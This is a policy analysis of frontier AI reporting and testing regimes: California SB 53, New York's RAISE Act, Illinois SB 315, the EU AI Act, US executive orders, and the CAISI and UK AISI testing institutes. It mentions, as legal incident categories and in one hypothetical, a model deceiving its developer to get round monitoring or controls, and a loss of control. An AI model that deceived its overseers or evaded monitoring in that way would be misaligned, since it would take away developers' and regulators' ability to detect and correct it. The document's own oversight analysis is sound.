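Companies already track research spending for budgets and tax. They also record staff numbers and computing use, although they would need common categories for computing use. None of these figures measures recursive self-improvement. Spending on computing power, for example, also rises when chips get more expensive or a company starts a larger training run. But officials could follow several of these figures together and ask questions when the figures change.

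This reply answers part of the objection. A duty to report a number can bind as soon as the law defines the number. It doesn't depend on defining when AI research becomes "too automated", as a duty to slow down at that point would. Khan herself considers transparency the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could set up fastest, using existing company reports and state laws as templates. She says the reports would need a fixed list of contents, a schedule, a place to be filed and someone to settle disputes over what companies black out. She also wants a regulator to hold a full, confidential copy.

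By that standard, all four proposals are incomplete, most obviously on timing. Anthropic's index went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an annual report could arrive after most of a change had happened. A reasonable start would be for companies to file quarterly figures on spending, staff and computing use with CAISI, under common definitions. Companies could still dispute the categories, so CAISI should publish its definitions and keep the final say over them.

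## What developers are legally required to report

The laws that already bind developers, or will from January 2027, require much less than quarterly figures on research automation. They mostly require companies to report incidents, such as a model helping someone to kill people. A government that wants to learn of a jump before any harm occurs needs capability reports, which would show that a model had become able to do something dangerous even if nobody had yet used it that way.

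### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
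- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

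The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, so it comes closest to a capability trigger. But it depends on what a model has done, and a model that is merely very good at virology or hacking doesn't meet it. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes actual harm, even if the model could help make a pathogen.

The list used to be wider. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that amendments to address opponents' concerns limited some categories to events that actually cause harm. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

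The final text still includes a finding that incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but under these definitions most reports would arrive only after people had been hurt.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. The total includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

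Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In the 15-day report, the developer only has to give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

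Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

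The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The amendments cut this maximum from $10 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. This may be the law's most useful provision for detecting jumps. If a company promised in its framework to tell the government whenever a model passed a danger threshold, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

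### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident, but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

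Reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries on internal use every three months. They may ask for a different schedule, but the office must approve it, which California does not require. Every two years, they must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people.

According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits.

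Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor could find that a company had left an important result out of its summaries on internal use, but perhaps not until a year later.

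The main reporting duties compare as follows:

| Law | Who is covered | Deadline for incidents | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days (24 hours if there is imminent danger to people) | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 72 hours (24 hours if there is imminent danger) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
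| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds as California | 72 hours (24 hours if there is imminent danger) | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

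In California, New York and Illinois, developers send 24-hour reports to whichever police or safety authority is appropriate for the danger. In all three states, only large developers face penalties for failing to report an incident.

### The European notification duty

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring capability reports. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the condition for "systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The condition in Article 51 is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

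In practice, this usually depends on the amount of computation. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they can often send the notification before training ends.

Developers must notify officials that a powerful model exists or is coming, but Article 52 doesn't require them to notify officials again when they discover a specific dangerous ability. If everyone already expects a model to be powerful, it is more important for officials to learn that it can help make a virus than that it has passed 10^25 operations.

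Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This list is wider than the American one because a single death or a badly damaged power grid can trigger a report.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for first reports. Companies that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, serious cybersecurity breaches (including theft of model weights) within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harms within 15. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets its legal duties in some other adequate way.

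Parts of the code do concern capabilities. Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market, with a short delay allowed in some cases. They update the report if a material change, such as better tools or more computing time per problem, undermines the earlier argument that the risks were acceptable. In their frameworks, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. That estimate could prepare officials for a jump if the company foresees it.

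### A Monday discovery under all four laws

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a company finds that a model still in training has passed the company's own danger threshold in biology. The model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon. Only the company's staff have used it so far.

The company has $5 billion in annual revenue, and its researchers use the model at offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. It has already used more than 10^26 operations on the training run. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by how much computation a company intends to use, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Before the run passed that threshold, the company could have argued that it didn't yet have a frontier model.

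The state deadlines for reporting incidents would be 72 hours (Thursday 4 March) and 15 days (16 March). Neither period has begun, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone. The 24-hour duty also requires a critical safety incident, so it doesn't apply either.

The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to evaluate it.

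The remaining reports are the summaries on internal use, which go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York and the emergency management agency in Illinois. If the company sent its last set on Friday 26 February, a three-month schedule makes the next due on 26 May, 86 days after the discovery.

Even then, the company might have grounds to leave the finding out. The definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage, use and deployment, but the duty to send summaries mentions only assessments of risk "resulting from internal use". The company could argue that its own vetted researchers won't make a weapon, and that the biology test was about what strangers might do after release. It could also treat theft of the weights as a risk from storing the model.

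A cautious lawyer would probably advise including the finding, since heavy internal use gives more people access to the model, and Illinois and New York might read the duty broadly. But the statutes don't specify what a summary must contain, so the company could mention that it assessed biological risk and judged its safeguards adequate, without giving the score or the date.

If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass 10^25 operations, which was well before Monday. The biology result doesn't require another notification on Monday, but if the company signed the code of practice, it will have to explain the result in its report to the AI Office around the time of release. If the company had no plan to put the model on the European market, it might not have to report anything to the Commission,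 because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

So the company doesn't have to tell any official about the finding that week. Three state agencies may receive some version of it by late May, and the public may hear nothing until the model is released. At release, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises the assessment and its result, but the company can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

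The company does have to act on its own finding. If its framework calls for stronger security at this threshold, California and New York can fine it for failing to provide that security. Illinois can't yet, because its framework requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The company could also break all three state laws if its chief executive told reporters on Tuesday that none of its models posed a serious biological risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

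An employee might tell the government first. California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to a state or federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A test result alone might not meet that standard, especially if the company keeps the model secure. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

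Small changes to the scenario would greatly change the reporting duties. If the model had deceived the company's monitoring system during ordinary use in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday and to California by 16 March. If thieves had copied the weights and nobody had been hurt, none of the three states would require an incident report, but the European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a theft.

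The simplest remedy would be to require companies to report confidentially, within 72 hours, when a model passes their own danger threshold. New York might not need a new statute for this, because the RAISE Act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change who was covered, but amendments removed that power.

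Such a duty would give companies a reason to set high thresholds or to avoid tests they might fail. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to run certain tests, and by requiring a report when a company decides it can't rule out a dangerous capability. Developers already make this kind of judgment for their most capable models. There are only a few such models a year, so there would be little paperwork.

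### The scientific panel's qualified alert

The EU can also learn about potentially risky models from sources other than their developers. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

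An alert can therefore concern a model that falls below the computation threshold. California's expert working group on frontier AI, in a 2025 report quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, saw this as a way to keep up with fast-moving science. An alert would be useful for a small but unusually capable biology model, if that model counts as general-purpose, or for a discovery about a model already on the market.

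The panel must give reasons for an alert, name a point of contact at the developer and describe the relevant facts, according to the text of the article at ai-act-law.eu. Under the article, the Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate after informing the AI Board of member state representatives, but it isn't required to.

The panel's power to issue alerts is also very new. The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's page on *Article 90*. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could issue one without the public finding out.

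The bigger weakness is that the panel may not learn of a problem. Its experts don't work inside the companies, so they are most likely to notice what a released model can do. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but they would first need some reason to suspect that developer. In the Monday case, the panel would know about the biology result only if someone told it.

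The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made requests for information that month. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documents that developers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine those who give incomplete or misleading answers. Officials could use a request to discover a capability that nobody had a duty to report, but they would have to know what to ask and when. Occasional requests are therefore a poor substitute for a prompt warning from the developer. The Commission can also restrict a model in some circumstances.

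### Late reporting in the Medicare portal case

The breach of an Australian government health portal that LawAI mentioned shows how long a government can wait to hear about even an actual incident. The breach of the portal, which serves the public health insurance scheme Medicare, happened in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI discovered it, depending on the exact dates in June and August.

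A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the second delay. It would not have shortened the first, because the deadlines in all three state laws start running only when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred. The only way to discover incidents sooner is to monitor what models do, and the laws leave the details of that monitoring to the companies.

The three state laws also probably would not have required a report, even if all had been in force. Under those laws, unauthorised access to a government website is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involves the kind of deception they describe. The European definition is wider, but LawAI found its scope uncertain, and it is unclear whether a European regulator would handle a breach in Australia. A company could comply with all of these laws and still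 tell the affected government late.

### Trade secrets, security and overlapping rules

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the bill.

Developers' concern about trade secrets has had the most visible effect on the laws. A detailed account of a model's abilities could help a competitor work out how the developer trained it. California therefore moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries. All three states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public records laws, and let developers redact what they publish.

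That is reasonable for information that would help competitors, but outside researchers can't check a confidential summary, and the state agencies that receive it may not have the staff to do so. The committee's analysis compares AI developers' knowledge of their models to the tobacco industry's concealed knowledge that smoking causes cancer. Requiring developers to publish little more than the fact that a model had passed a threshold, and when, would reveal almost nothing useful to competitors.

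The security objection is stronger for biology than for most subjects. A report that explained exactly how a model could help make a pathogen would be dangerous, and a state emergency office could become a target for spies. SB 53 requires "all necessary precautions" and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's rule is slightly weaker, requiring "all reasonable precautions" and limiting access to authorised staff. Keeping dangerous details out of the report would protect them better. An official who learns that a model has passed a threshold can arrange to see the evidence on a secure system.

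Companies also dislike having to follow several similar laws. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72-hour rule a "marked departure" from California's 15 days. An incident covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws would have to be reported to four offices, because Illinois also requires a report to its Attorney General. If the incident also met the European definition, the AI Office would be a fifth recipient.

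The three states ask for nearly the same few facts, so a company could limit the extra work by writing one report and sending it to everyone within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York's amendments may make it easier to comply in several states. The remaining differences are mostly in registration duties, fees and audits.

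The state laws also allow for a single federal report. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include comparable independent audits. Congress could instead end the overlap by overriding the state laws, but this would also end the reporting they require unless Congress created an equivalent duty.

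Voluntary reporting would also avoid the overlap, but its record is poor. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 companies a Stanford group studied regularly produce incident reports, and that the average transparency score the group gave the companies fell over the previous year.

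## Government testing: access, staff and secrecy

A developer's report about its model is only a claim, so someone in government has to check it. To do that, the government needs the model itself early enough for the results to matter, staff who know how to test it, and computers secure enough to protect it from foreign spies. It also needs a way to exchange secret information with the developer, because each knows things about the danger that the other doesn't.

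### What testers need

Government testers' access to a model is most useful before release or heavy internal use, while a bad result can still change the developer's plans. Access must also last long enough to complete the test, which takes weeks for a laboratory trial.

Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards. When a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task, which is what matters if someone later steals the weights or gets round the safeguards. In a May 2026 press release, CAISI said that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

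Testers need a record of every step an AI agent takes. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, gives an example from the researcher Sayash Kapoor. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake while doing so, and a tester who checks only the booking will miss it. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

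Some tests also depend on classified knowledge. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who can join evaluations and give feedback. The agreements cover models already on the market as well as new ones, so CAISI can look for capabilities that were missed before release.

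By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so five major developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

### The executive order of June 2026

A month later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the lead on cyber testing to other agencies. Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws had alarmed officials. Trump had postponed the signing in May, saying he disliked parts of the order and worried that it would weaken the United States in its competition with China. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.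 Officials had also discussed making government approval mandatory.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does neither. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for using it. The process has four steps:

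1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model's cyber capabilities reach a classified threshold.
3. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

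The developer has to volunteer both to find out whether the model is covered and then to hand it over. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company that gave testers two days would still comply.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as several news reports said. That gives the government earlier access when a developer releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But the order sets no limit on internal use. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research, and plans to give it to partners on 1 June. The government might not get access until May, when the company's staff could already have used the model for four months.

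The order also covers only cyber capability, so a model that made a large jump in virology but none in hacking would not reach the threshold. Unlike CAISI's agreements, the order does not provide for retesting a model after release.

This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or any other permit for new models. Even so, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

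### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Officials planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than a month later, the government still hadn't published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

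Governments have good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer could train a model on published questions, which would ruin the test, and attackers might learn from a precise description of the threshold which abilities the government fears most. These reasons apply much less to the details of the procedure, such as how long a review takes, who sees the results and how a developer can dispute them.

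The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that a classified threshold also lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone. Outsiders could compare the two versions when Anthropic reworded its upper threshold for biological weapons, but they wouldn't know if the NSA changed its threshold. They also couldn't tell whether a rise in the number of covered models came from better models or a lower threshold.

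Another law firm, A&O Shearman, notes that the order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank or power company with early access can find and fix flaws in its systems before others can.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes using research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the evidence, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners.

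This would be an improvement, because a second team can find technical errors without any secrets becoming public. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them for other work, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. A second assessment would also take up some of the 30 days.

Jake Taylor, who established the centre that became CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that capabilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. He calls for public, standardised testing tools, which would let universities and smaller countries check models too. A government could use these tools alongside secret tests. It could also keep its secret questions private while publishing how many models it had examined and how many had passed the threshold.

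### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step relied on companies to check themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and an order he signed the same day tells federal agencies to use it.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

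- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

Unlike the June order, the accord covers biology and monitoring during training. But none of its four layers involves a government tester. An auditor who found that a model had become unexpectedly dangerous would report it to the company's board. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

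On 4 October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in February 2027. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

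After that meeting, Clayton said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. A duty to report only these incidents would leave the same gap as the state laws. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

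In November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes as the first state-run AI testing programme, at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, and a $500 million public-private partnership will provide computing power. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it has no access to unreleased models. It might discover a capability after a model is released, but it can't warn of a jump before then.

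### CAISI and UK AISI compared

CAISI has the access that New York lacks, but little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts CAISI's total funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

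The two most recent comparisons with Britain both imply that UK AISI's annual budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. The Associated Press says CAISI gets about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. It leaves out the loan, so CAISI's funding is $10 million, and eight times that is $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. It includes the loan, which brings CAISI's funding to $15 million, and six times that is $90 million.

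| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Known testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Multiple vulnerabilities credited to it in recent developer reports |
| Publication | Officials asked it in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments | Still published results in December 2026 |

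OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests UK AISI tests safeguards more, or more usefully. It is weaker evidence about the rest of CAISI's work, because companies choose what to put in these reports and CAISI may have passed on findings in confidence.

UK AISI also has better connections within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Through these links, testers can draw on classified knowledge and get their results to people who can act on them.

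CAISI has had a much less stable year. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. NIST still published its joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 that summer.

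CAISI continued to test models in private, so the government could still learn about a jump. Publishing the results would let outside researchers compare them with the developers' claims and point out mistakes. Without publication, a company could describe the government's findings selectively and nobody outside would know.

The administration has since renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had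 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A warning is more useful if it quickly reaches someone with authority, but a tester who depends on that person's approval has a reason to soften it. Sending every result to Congress and the White House at the same time, in confidence if necessary, would reduce that risk.

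### What it means to lack a statute

The White House could make all these changes easily because no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. As of July 2026, a bill that would do so had passed only a House committee. A commerce secretary can rename CAISI, change its priorities or stop its publications, and no law requires developers to answer its questions.

No law requires other officials to use CAISI's test results. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to take Mythos and Fable offline in June. Transformer reports that the evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

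UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, although it has more influence. Its access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Depending on its wording, such a bill could require companies to give the institute access, at least to models they want to sell in Britain.

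The main benefit of giving CAISI a permanent legal basis would be that ending its testing, or hiding the results, would take a vote in Congress instead of an instruction from the White House. A statute wouldn't guarantee good testing, because Congress could still underfund CAISI or describe its tests in such detail that they soon went out of date.

### Too few testers, too many releases

Better legal protection might also help with recruitment, since experts are more likely to join an organisation they expect to last. The people CAISI needs can earn far more at the companies whose models it tests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre needs resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays keep knowledge current, but some testers may then expect to work for a developer next, and the government keeps losing people who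 remember how earlier models behaved.

Mary Ellen Callahan argues in *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. A well-staffed testing centre can't make up for lost expertise in other agencies, because a warning about a pathogen or a power grid has to go to someone there who understands it.

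Meanwhile, the number of models to test keeps growing. One tracker put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to R&D World (2026). If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements released a model every 49 days, testers would face about 37 models a year. With a 30-day review for each, about three reviews would be under way at any time:

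5 × 30 / 49 ≈ 3.1

At 37 models a year, the 90-day reviews in the earlier draft would have meant testing about nine models at a time, and a developer's next model would have arrived before testers finished the last. That is a fair argument for the shorter period. CAISI has done about 40 evaluations, or about two a month if it began with the first agreements in August 2024. Testing 37 models a year would require about three a month. Testers could save time by giving most new versions a quick check and fully reviewing only those that do unusually well.

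Thirty days is enough time to test a model on a cyber range but not to run a laboratory trial. Funding also limits testing, since five trials like the one with novices, at $1.9 million each, would use nearly all of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also says that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems. Hiring more testers would help institutes test more models, but it would not fix tests that have become too easy for the newest ones. UK AISI's Zero Energy range already needs a harder successor, and an institute with only enough staff to keep up with releases has nobody free to build one.

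### Knowledge locked behind clearances

Even a well-funded tester may misjudge a result without knowing what real attackers are trying to do. Intelligence agencies know some of this, but much of it is classified. AI companies know what their models can do and see how people try to misuse them. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group is stuck on one stage of making a weapon, while a company knows that its new model has become very good at that stage. Each fact might look routine to the people who hold it, and only someone who knew both would recognize the urgent danger.

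Hersman proposes her fusion center to close this gap. Without it, she thinks, knowledge of how hostile actors try to get and use dangerous AI capabilities will stay behind "highly classified walls". She compares the government's handling of Mythos and Fable in June to a "pickup game", in which officials and the company lacked a shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. She thinks the two sides need structures and working relationships before the next crisis, but that the trust needed to build them is low because the government's action looked arbitrary and punitive.

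Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. Hersman notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to name a single "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks, and that the Center for a New American Security recommends more sharing with the industry. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argues for giving frontier developers national security intelligence. Sharing intelligence is less restrictive than licensing, because it helps companies decide what to test for without limiting what they may build.

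Sharing secrets has drawbacks, though. Each company would need staff with security clearances, which not all of its best researchers could get or would want. A cleared employee might learn that a certain ability is dangerous but be unable to tell the engineers why they should block it. Officials could partly solve this by passing on only an instruction, such as a list of topics that need stronger safeguards, but the engineers would have to trust the list without seeing the intelligence behind it.

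A fusion center could also favour the companies inside it. They would learn about threats before smaller rivals, and could use regular meetings with officials to argue against regulation. Foreign developers would probably be left out, although their open-weight models may give attackers the same abilities a few months later. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects more broadly to treating AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He told the Associated Press that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil liberties, and that officials should explain such decisions in public.

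These objections are stronger against a body that decides what companies may release than against one that only exchanges information. A centre limited to sharing threat information could start with biology, where Hersman finds no established channels, and report to Congress on how many warnings it passed on and how long each took.

### The case for voluntary access

An exchange of this kind depends on cooperation, as does most testing. Supporters of voluntary access point out that five major developers already let CAISI test models before release. These developers often supply versions without safeguards, which officials might struggle to get from an unwilling company. Agreements can also change faster than laws. CAISI renegotiated its existing ones to reflect new government priorities, and they leave room to respond to further advances in AI.

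Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that the short gap between releases is a reason for voluntary agreements, which at least let the government measure progress and risk. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hold back innovation, whoever runs it.

Each copy of an unreleased model also gives thieves another target. A developer that can refuse access can insist on good security before granting it. The June order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework. Testers can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's own computers, though the company may then be able to see what they are testing for. That is unacceptable when the questions are classified, so either the model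 has to be moved to a secure computer or a secure computer has to be brought to the company.

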